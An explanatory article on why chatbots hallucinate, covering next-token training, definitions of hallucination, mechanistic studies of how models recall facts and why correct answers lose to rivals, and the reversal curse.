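# Why chatbots misjoin facts: hallucination and unreliability in language models

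## How a chatbot is made from human text, and what counts as a hallucination

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Chatbots make many true statements, but they also make false ones just as fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucinations.

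*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at the company, and gave three different titles, all wrong. In the research paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put the same question to three chatbots without web search. ChatGPT named a 2002 Carnegie Mellon dissertation titled "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek named a 2005 Harvard dissertation on algebraic methods, and Llama named a 2007 MIT dissertation about learning to play games. The real dissertation dates from 2001 and has none of these titles.

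Boosting and online algorithms are real topics in Kalai's field, the universities exist, and the titles sound like dissertation titles, but the combination is false. Such an answer is a misjoined fact, a false statement made of parts that the model has learned but that do not belong together.

### A machine for continuing text

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "so long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15, and assigns a probability to every other word in its vocabulary. To write, the program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A chatbot produces its answer by repeating this process, so each new word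 depends on the question and on everything the model has already written, including any mistakes.

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers breaks into 27 tokens. Splitting words into tokens can make it hard for a model to count letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it wrongly answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The network receives the word as something like D, EEP, SEE, K, rather than as individual letters. A related model that spelled the word out before answering counted correctly.

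The network's predictions come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, software runs the network over trillions of tokens. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual token, so it is 0.82 for a probability of 0.44 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The formula doesn't take into account whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence gets the same penalty as a true one if the network predicts them equally well.

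*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a family of models in unusual detail. Its 32-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one of these adjustable numbers) was pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, including web pages, code and scientific literature. About 10 trillion of the family's pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning software generated or rewrote them. So people no longer write everything a model learns from, although the models that produce synthetic text themselves learned from human writing.

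### Why the text is not a table of facts

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. It will continue "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" more accurately if its weights link the book to Virginia Woolf. Jurafsky and Martin list this example alongside another, "The professor said that", where the next word is "he". If the training text repeats that pattern often enough, the model will link professors with men. It learns both links through the same procedure, which does not distinguish knowledge from prejudice.

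A database of dissertations would have a row for each person, with columns for title, university and year, and a search for a missing person would return nothing. Pretraining text contains fragments of this information, scattered across personal web pages, citations and footnotes. Each fragment gives a fact in whatever word order its writer used, and people repeat some facts far more than others. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, while a private citizen's may appear once, in an obituary. As OpenAI points out, nobody has labelled the statements true or false.

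Unlike a search engine, which can return no results, the network always returns a full set of probabilities that add up to one. It will therefore give some title unless the words "I don't know" score higher.

Chatbots rarely misspell words, and OpenAI uses this to explain which errors to expect. Spelling follows patterns that recur in every document, so more training removes the mistakes. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so the rest of the text doesn't help to predict it. Invented dissertation titles probably look convincing because the style of real titles is very predictable, even though their content is not.

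### From text predictor to assistant

A network that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early failure in which a user asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable continuation of the text but useless as an answer.

Developers deal with this in post-training. They first train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Then they show it pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one, and adjust its weights to make the preferred answer more likely. Finally, they have it practise on problems, such as mathematics, where software can check the result. This stage also trains the model to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning steps before its answer.

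Post-training does not check whether answers are true. In one of the textbook's preference examples, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, and the preferred answer falsely claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. In another, a correct definition of malaria is reasonably preferred to an admission of not knowing what it is. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Some developers now encourage abstention, or declining to answer. The K2 Team, for example, included it in one of the five skill areas in which it trained separate versions of its largest model before merging them.

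Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the chatbot, but the context changes. The context is the text the model is currently processing, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation, any documents, and the model's own answer so far. When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction enters the context but doesn't change the weights, so it is lost when the conversation ends. A chatbot with web search copies pages into the context. If a user pasted in Kalai's CV, the model would only have to find the title and repeat it, instead of producing it from the weights, as it must without the CV.

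### How an answer comes out of the network

Nearly all current chatbots use a network design called the transformer. Suppose someone asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The program splits the question into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers (5,120 in the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model). This list is the hidden state at that token's position. A stack of layers, 64 in this model, then revises it one layer at a time.

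A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the hidden state at the end of the question can take in something from "wrote" and from "Origin" and "Species" earlier on. The feed-forward block works on each position separately and contributes whatever its weights associate with the material already there. Both parts add their output to the hidden state and do not overwrite it:

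new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Information can therefore build up from layer to layer, and a later layer can use what an earlier one supplied.

After the last layer, the network turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, some 250,000 in this case. These scores are the logits. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

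p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token whose logit is 2 higher than a rival's is thus about 7.4 times as probable. The program takes the most probable token or, depending on a setting called temperature, sometimes a less probable one, which is how one chatbot can give three titles for one dissertation. Here "Charles" should win. The program appends it to the context, and "Darwin" is then easy. A wrong name would have come out by exactly the same steps.

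### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This is close to everyday usage but narrower than usage in the research literature. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any claim that the original article did not support, even a true one. Later it came to mean mainly false claims about the world. To cover both uses, a hallucination can be defined as a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the material given to the model does not support.

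*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a factuality hallucination as output that conflicts with facts about the world and a faithfulness hallucination as output that conflicts with the supplied text or instructions. In Liu and colleagues' example of a faithfulness hallucination, a news item reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed the forecast of $2.3 billion, but the summary states that the company beat expectations. A reader can see the error without outside knowledge.

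The two standards can also disagree. Suppose the supplied passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks the model where Holmes lives. If the model replies that a fictional character has no real address, its answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who measures hallucination should state which "world" the answers must match, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This seems right, particularly for headline figures, because a claim that some method cuts hallucinations by 40% could refer to either standard.

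Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to keep the word for confident errors and count "I don't know" separately, because only an admission of doubt warns the reader. Of the 91 papers they examined with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so.

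Some critics would drop the word "hallucination", because a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, and a chatbot reciting a birthday perceives nothing. One alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell, with no intent to deceive, to fill gaps in memory. The term suits a model with no record of the birthday, so Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that persist however the question is reworded. Others use it more loosely. *ReFACT* (2025), a test built around scientific errors, applies it to fluent statements with subtle mistakes, such as "mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration". Respiration actually uses glucose up.

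The other rival term is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *Ethics and Information Technology* that it describes the output of language models, whether true or false. This is a fair account of pretraining, given how the penalty works. It fits less well after post-training on problems with checked answers, which rewards being right. The term also does little to explain why one answer is wrong and the next one right, since it applies to both.

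### Four causes of a wrong answer

The simplest cause is that the model never learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. The model had probably never learned the date.

Models sometimes fail to recall facts that are stored in their weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, describe a model that can name the club where Oasis played their first gig, the Boardwalk, but cannot say which famous band first played there. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the original passage up to the missing name, the strongest models could supply 95–98% of the facts, yet without a chain of thought they failed to recall 25–33%. The test of recall was strict, since a model had to answer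 four differently worded questions correctly, two of them reversed. The share of stored facts is surely lower for obscure material, because developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia. Still, many errors that look like ignorance are failures of recall. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that supplying the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 open models made on English questions with longer answers.

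A model can also join known facts wrongly. Liu and colleagues give the example "Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023". Murakami is a famous novelist and the prize is real, but it went to Jon Fosse. People make a related mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a "semantic illusion", and Kim and colleagues use the term for any error that a model makes on one wording of a question but not on another.

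Finally, the training text may be wrong. Many people have written that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model that repeats the claim has predicted its training text accurately. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

A wrong answer does not show which of these causes produced it. Kalai's real title may be missing from the weights of all those chatbots, or it may be there and they produced a more typical-sounding one instead. Kim and colleagues propose asking the question in about ten different wordings, none of which adds a hint. If any wording gets the right answer, the fact was in the weights. If none does, the fact is probably missing, though another wording might still have worked. The test has some practical use, because in their experiments existing remedies worked far better on errors that a rewording could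 fix than on errors that no rewording fixed. However, it can misclassify falsehoods that the model learned from its training text. The model may give the same wrong answer to all ten wordings, and the test would then count the error as missing knowledge.

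## How a model recalls a fact, and how a correct answer inside it can lose

Researchers have traced, mostly in small models, how a model retrieves a fact from its weights, such as "Warsaw" when asked "Where was Marie Curie born?" The broad outline has held up reasonably well.

The early layers mainly process the name. Attention only reaches backwards, so the last token of "Marie Curie" is the first position whose hidden state can represent the whole name. There the feed-forward blocks add much of what the weights associate with Curie, perhaps physics, radium, Poland, Paris and Warsaw. Attention then carries the relation (here, that the question asks for a birthplace) to the last position in the text, where the model produces the answer. In the later layers, attention brings the attribute that fits the relation from the name's hidden state to that last position. If this works, "Warsaw" gets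 the highest logit.

### How researchers traced the route

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that a feed-forward block has almost the same form as a type of artificial memory:

output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the hidden state, each row of K is a key, and the matching row of V is its value. The block compares x with every key, f turns each comparison into a strength, and the block adds up the values in proportion to those strengths. Geva and colleagues proposed that a key matches some pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that usually follow that pattern.

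Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to locate facts inside GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts, adding random noise to the tokens of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the run without noise. Restoring the one in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention output recovered only 1.6.

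They also edited facts in the model using a method called ROME, which treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward block as a memory where a key k (the pattern for "Space Needle") retrieves a value v. ROME searches for a v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that Wk = v while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

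Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between positions instead. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. When they stopped the last position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this drop came from blocking earlier layers. They take this as evidence that the relation reaches the last position before the model extracts the attribute.

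They also converted the hidden state at the name into scores for words. For Iron Man, the top words included Marvel, Stark and armor. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok, so the network had gathered some wrong material before it chose an answer. Switching off the early feed-forward blocks cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. In the hidden state at the name, the right answer ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average, but the extraction step raised it to first in what attention passed to the last position. They observed this extraction in only 68% of GPT-2's answers, so about a third came out in some other way.

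### What later work changed

Later studies support the order of events better than they support any particular storage site. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that editing layers other than the ones where tracing had located a fact could still change it, and that tracing results gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence that a fact was stored where ROME edited it.

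*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also questions whether such an edit changes a fact at all. It describes an edit that makes GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada. In its tests, ROME's edits carried over poorly to synonyms and to the same fact stated the other way round. The paper concludes that the method alters something closer to "brittle patterns of token expression" than to knowledge.

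The balance between attention and feed-forward blocks varies too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that most GPT-type models lose facts when their early feed-forward blocks are cut off, but that early attention matters more in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2-3B. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the noise-and-repair experiment on four models and found the same two sites in all of them: feed-forward blocks at the end of the name and attention at the answer position. Recall was more spread out in the models that fill in masked words rather than writing from left to right. Opinion has moved roughly toward the view in the title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026).

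The most useful refinement for explaining wrong answers may be that recall works by addition. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts of the form "X plays the sport of". Some heads attended mostly to the person and raised the scores of that person's attributes, sometimes including irrelevant ones. Others attended mostly to the relation and raised the scores of sports in general, without favouring the right one. A third kind did both. In the Curie question, "Warsaw" should score highest because it is both a city and connected with Curie. But so is "Paris", and the model outputs whichever has the larger total.

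### Readable but not chosen

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, studied how a right answer loses this contest. (This is a different paper from the one by Sok and colleagues with the same main title.) They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. The models answered only 14–28% correctly.

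They measured "read" and "write" separately. "Read" measures whether the first token of the right answer can be decoded from the hidden states in the middle of the network. "Write" measures whether that token ranks first at the end, among tokens containing a letter or digit. The interesting failures are those in which the token is readable but does not rank first at the end.

Whether a token is readable depends on the method, so they used three readers. The logit lens applies the network's own final step to a middle layer, as if the network ended there. The tuned reader first translates the middle layer's hidden state into the form the last layer uses. The trained probe is a small extra model that learned from 1,500 other questions to tell right tokens from wrong ones. For each reader, the right token had to outscore up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions of the same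 kind. A hidden state that carried only the idea of "some city" would therefore not favour Warsaw over other birthplaces. As a control, they trained a second probe the same way, but with randomly chosen "right" answers.

| Reader | Failures in which the right token was readable, by model |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned reader | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three agreeing | 10–16% |
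| Probe trained on random answers | 10–15% |

Guessing at random among nine candidates would be right about 11% of the time, close to the control's accuracy. The trained probe beat the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so the signal is real. But any single reader found the signal in only a minority of failures, and the readers often disagreed about which ones. In the rest, the fact may be missing from the weights, or the model may not have recalled it during the run.

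### The selection margin

Whether the network writes a readable token depends on the selection margin, which is the right token's logit minus the logit of its strongest rival:

M = z_right − z_rival

The right token ranks first if M is positive, and the rival ranks first if M is negative. The rival can win this way even when a probe could clearly read the right token a few layers earlier.

Each logit also splits into two parts. The baseline is what a token gets from the average hidden state over all the test questions. The remainder comes from the particular question. Here is how that might look for Curie, with invented numbers and with each city as a single token:

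| | Warsaw | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Added by this question | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The question raises Warsaw's score by 2.0 relative to Paris's. But Paris is much more common in the training text, so its score starts 2.5 higher, and the margin is −0.5. Paris is therefore about 1.6 times as probable as Warsaw, and a program that always takes the top token will answer "Paris" every time.

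In the real failures Ruscio and Thompson studied, the baseline favoured the winning wrong token over the right one 67–82% of the time, depending on the model. Its average advantage over all failures was 1.1 to 2.0 logits, again depending on the model. Tokens with higher baselines also tended to be more frequent in ordinary text, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57, but frequency explained only a small part of the errors. When they removed the component that tracks word frequency from the final hidden state, the right token came first in only 2–5% of failures, compared with 0.5–2% after a random change of the same size.

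### What the repairs achieved

Giving the right token more support worked far better. The network computes a token's logit by multiplying the final hidden state h by a list of numbers specific to that token. Scaled to length one, this list gives a direction u, and the token's support is h · u. Ruscio and Thompson replaced h with

h + (T − h · u) u

where T is the median support that right tokens had when the same model succeeded. In the eight models this put the right token first in 83–92% of failures. A random push of the same size did so in fewer than 1%. Setting the rival's support to a typical level, without helping the right token, did so in only 3–8%, presumably because the right token often remained too weak to win.

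The edit could not repair some failures because raising the right answer's score can also raise the wrong one's. This happens when their directions overlap, as those for Warsaw and Paris do. Suppose the edit raises Warsaw from 8.5 to 10 and Paris from 9.0 to 9.4, which puts Warsaw ahead. If Paris had started at 9.8, it would have reached 10.2 and kept its lead. Ruscio and Thompson could calculate before making any edit whether the wrong answer would stay ahead. It would in 7–16% of failures, and the edit repaired none of those. The edit was less effective on small models of a newer family, Qwen3. It repaired 47% of failures in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85% in the 14-billion one.

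The high repair rates don't prove that the models had the answers all along. The edit uses the right answer, so it comes close to inserting that answer directly. It also worked on failures where the logit lens showed no trace of the right token. When Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures in which the right answer had lost by a similar margin, the edit repaired the readable ones less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points.

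A correct first token usually didn't lead to a correct answer. When the researchers applied the edit while the model was writing, it began with the right token in 83–93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31–38%. The edit affects one step, and the network has to produce the rest on its own. A first token such as "San" could begin San Diego, San Antonio or San Francisco, so restoring it may do little to determine the full answer.

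The study covers small open models, one collection of questions and very short answers. It corrects a serious error in an earlier version, where the software rescaled the final hidden state twice. For one model, predictions reconstructed from that state matched the model's actual top choice only 16% of the time, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their claim that models fall into two types, those that lack support for the right answer and those in which a rival answer is too strong. They still treat some of the paired comparisons as provisional, because the software matched records by question text and may have confused repeated questions.

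### Larger models

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found evidence of similar losses in models of up to 72 billion parameters. They added up the probability of every token that could begin the right answer. In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" had a probability of 0.24, "C" (for "Cathedral") 0.13 and "St" 0.12, for a total of about 0.5. But the program picks single tokens, so it picked "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which had a probability of 0.31.

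Across nine models trained as assistants, 16–47% of wrong answers came when the model had put a total probability of at least 0.2 on the right answer's opening tokens, and the share rose with model size. These figures probably overstate how often the model had the right answer. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose a valid first token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability on "Adam" may have been for "Adam Levine" from the start. In the remaining cases, which made up 3–10% of all wrong answers, the model chose a first token that didn't fit the right answer.

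In the larger assistants, the split between spellings mostly disappeared, and a wrong token won because it was even more probable than the correct one. In these first-token losses, the wrong token had an average probability of 0.31 in the smallest Qwen assistant and 0.57 in the largest. In models with only pretraining, it stayed around 0.3 at every size. Post-training seems to make models assign a higher probability to their top choice, whether or not it is right.

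Hints are another way to test whether a losing answer is available. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the word. For a definition of "unilateralism", the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in 20 out of 20 attempts. It never did so when it retried without the letter or with a wrong letter. Across all the English words that six models had failed to produce in 21 attempts, giving the first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points over a plain retry.

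The letter may give the answer away. Someone who hears that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer. Xia and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate recall from a narrowed search. Sok and colleagues tested this possibility by giving four models either the right opening token or a wrong one of the same type that the model had considered about equally likely, such as "L" for London. The models usually changed their answers in both cases, but they continued the right opening with more confidence than the wrong one in 60–67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. This suggests that the models have some stored but weak knowledge of the answer.

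### Why the wording matters

A narrow margin also explains how a model can answer a question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. In the invented example, if a different layout raised Warsaw's score by 0.8, to 9.3, Warsaw would beat Paris without any change in what the model has learned about Curie.

Ruscio and Thompson looked for real cases by keeping each question the same and varying the text around it, for instance writing "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:", or leaving out an instruction to answer briefly. In each of the eight models, they found 18 to 45 questions that the model answered correctly in one format and failed in another. That is a small share of the 500 questions, but the models had answered only 69 to 140 of them correctly in the standard format.

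For each pair, they copied the hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network, and let the remaining layers run. This restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying a hidden state from a different question restored it in at most 12%, so the original state carried something specific to the fact. Copying only the output of the late feed-forward blocks also worked in 50–90% of cases. Copying only the output of late attention worked less well and less consistently.

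The failing layout had therefore delivered too little support for the answer to the last position, even though the weights were the same in both runs. In the recall route, attention uses the last position's hidden state to pick an attribute from the name. That hidden state depends on all the text before it, so a small change in the surrounding words may alter how much support for "Warsaw" reaches the last position. However, the transplants do not show where the difference first arises, and copying from the middle layers often worked about as well.

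One result seems to conflict with this. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Both findings can hold if rewording helps some questions and harms others, so that the effects cancel out on average. No single style of question would then reliably produce better answers.

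Models seem especially likely to fail to recall rare facts, even ones they have stored. In Calderon and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least popular. But without a chain of thought, it recalled 85% of the stored popular facts and only 63% of the stored rare ones. A chain of thought, which gives the network another chance to retrieve the fact, raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

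## Why a fact learned in one direction may be missing in the other

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this kind of failure its name. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. The earlier question about Oasis and the Boardwalk club is another example.

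When a model fails to recall a fact in reverse, it can produce a misjoined fact instead. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 which line of the US national anthem follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", and it answered correctly. When they gave it that next line and asked which line comes before it, it answered with the line about the rocket's red glare, which is one line too early.

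Reversing a fact does not always produce a fair test question. "Curie was a physicist" is true, but nobody could identify Curie from "a physicist" alone. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point and warns that a careless test may measure "inappropriate over-reversal" instead. A fair test needs a description that fits only one person.

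### Teaching a model invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues wanted facts that no model could have seen before, so they had GPT-4 invent some, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, training the finished model a little further on a small collection of new text. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first and thirty always with the description first, each in 30 different wordings. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn the general pattern that such statements can be reversed.

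The questions used wordings that were not in the training text. These are the results for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

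A model that scores zero may still have learned something weakly, for example if the right answer was only slightly less probable than a wrong one. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues took the facts trained with the name first, gave the model the description, and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven, the right name scored slightly lower on average. The test therefore found no evidence that training had helped the model in the reverse direction.

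More training text didn't help, and neither did other training settings or a switch to a Llama model. Fine-tuning on a few dozen facts is not much like pretraining, but Berglund and colleagues cite two other groups who reached similar results by different methods. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic text and found that they completely failed to reverse facts. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training examples influence the output of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model predicted B from A, examples with A before B influenced it far more than examples with B before A.

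### The test on real celebrities

The Tom Cruise example comes from a second experiment, which is weaker evidence. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in 33% of those pairs. A pair counted as a success if any of ten attempts was right, because the question asked for any child and the model might reasonably name a sibling. Single attempts were right 28% of the time on average.

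The 79% and the 33% are not directly comparable, because the second test included only pairs that GPT-4 already knew from child to parent. Its child-to-parent score on those pairs was therefore 100% by construction, and pairs it knew only from parent to child were left out. The gap would presumably have been smaller if the test had started from a list of parents and kept those whose children GPT-4 could name.

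OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and the prompt offered "I don't know" as an acceptable reply. Llama-1 models with no post-training were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training is unlikely to be the full explanation. But Mary Lee Pfeiffer is a far more obscure name than Tom Cruise, and a model probably recalls less when prompted with a rare name, whatever order the training text used. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what that text contained. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative, and the evidence that establishes the effect comes from the experiment with invented celebrities.

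### Why learning B from A does not teach A from B

Suppose a training document reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the network has to predict the film's title, it has already seen the director's name. The software adjusts the weights to make the title more probable after that name, and the hidden state at "Barrington" comes to carry information about the film. The network also has to predict "Daphne" and "Barrington", but only from the text before them, which doesn't mention the film, so training on this sentence never rewards producing the name from the film. Berglund and colleagues, who call the adjustment "myopic", offer this as a sketch of an explanation.

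Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, put it in terms of probabilities. If a always comes before b, training raises p(b | a), the probability of b given a, with no guarantee about p(a | b). The two are related by Bayes' rule:

p(a | b) = p(b | a) p(a) / Σ p(b | a′) p(a′)

where the sum runs over every candidate name a′. So the forward knowledge does fix the reverse answer in principle. To use it, though, the model would have to go through all the names it knows and check which of them leads to this film. Nothing in the recall route described earlier does that. The network looks up what goes with the name it has been given, which also fits the finding that ROME's edits carried over poorly to the same fact stated the other way round.

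Language models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt, because both items are in the text and attention can find either one. When Berglund and colleagues put a statement about an invented celebrity in the prompt, after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of almost every size reversed it with 100% accuracy. The smallest scored 96.67% in one of the two directions. A chatbot with the relevant page in its prompt should therefore rarely get this kind of question wrong.

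Models evidently learn that "composer of" and "composed by" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled training data to separate two possible causes of reversal failures, word order and a failure to learn inverse relations, and attributed them to word order. When the training data gave facts in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

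Lv and colleagues also tested whether the training task is responsible. They used GLM, a family of language models that developers can train either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. After fine-tuning on facts about invented celebrities by next-token prediction, two GLM models scored 0% when tested in the reverse direction. After fine-tuning on the same facts by blank-filling, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 88% and the 10-billion-parameter model scored 74%.

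### Training on text written backwards

Golovneva and colleagues think that only the most common facts appear in both orders, even in training data that covers much of the internet. Many facts appear only once, and so in only one order.

Their remedy is to train the model on every document twice, once as written and once backwards. The best versions keep names intact, so that "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". The reversed text works almost like a second language, and what the model learns from it carries over to ordinary text.

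On pairs of made-up code names, models given standard training scored 0% in the reverse direction, while those trained on reversed text with the names kept intact scored 100%. When the words within names were reversed too, the score was 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, possibly because the model had learned the names backwards and could not restore their word order.

The method also partly worked on invented biographies. The model's accuracy at naming a person rose from 0% to 99% when it was given six details about them, but stayed at 0% when it was given only the date of birth. In the reversed biography the name comes after all the other details, and Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the model ties the name to the details jointly, so one detail isn't enough to retrieve it. A model that could give the full name 99% of the time could also give the last name alone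 only 0.3% of the time, apparently because it needed to write the first name before the last.

The gains were modest with real text. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and gave it ten attempts to name a celebrity when given the name of a parent. It succeeded in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a model given standard training with the same amount of computing. The relative improvement was large, but the model was small and knew very little about celebrities in either direction.

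Later work has looked for simpler changes to the data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report that their data recipe raised a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. They also prove that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with this recipe, which counts against the view that left-to-right models cannot do it.

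### Is the problem one of binding?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, object that reversed text and blank-filling don't address the underlying problem. They think the network fails to treat Daphne Barrington as the same person when she is the subject of a question and when she is the answer. This resembles the binding problem in psychology and neuroscience, the puzzle of how a brain joins scattered information into a single concept.

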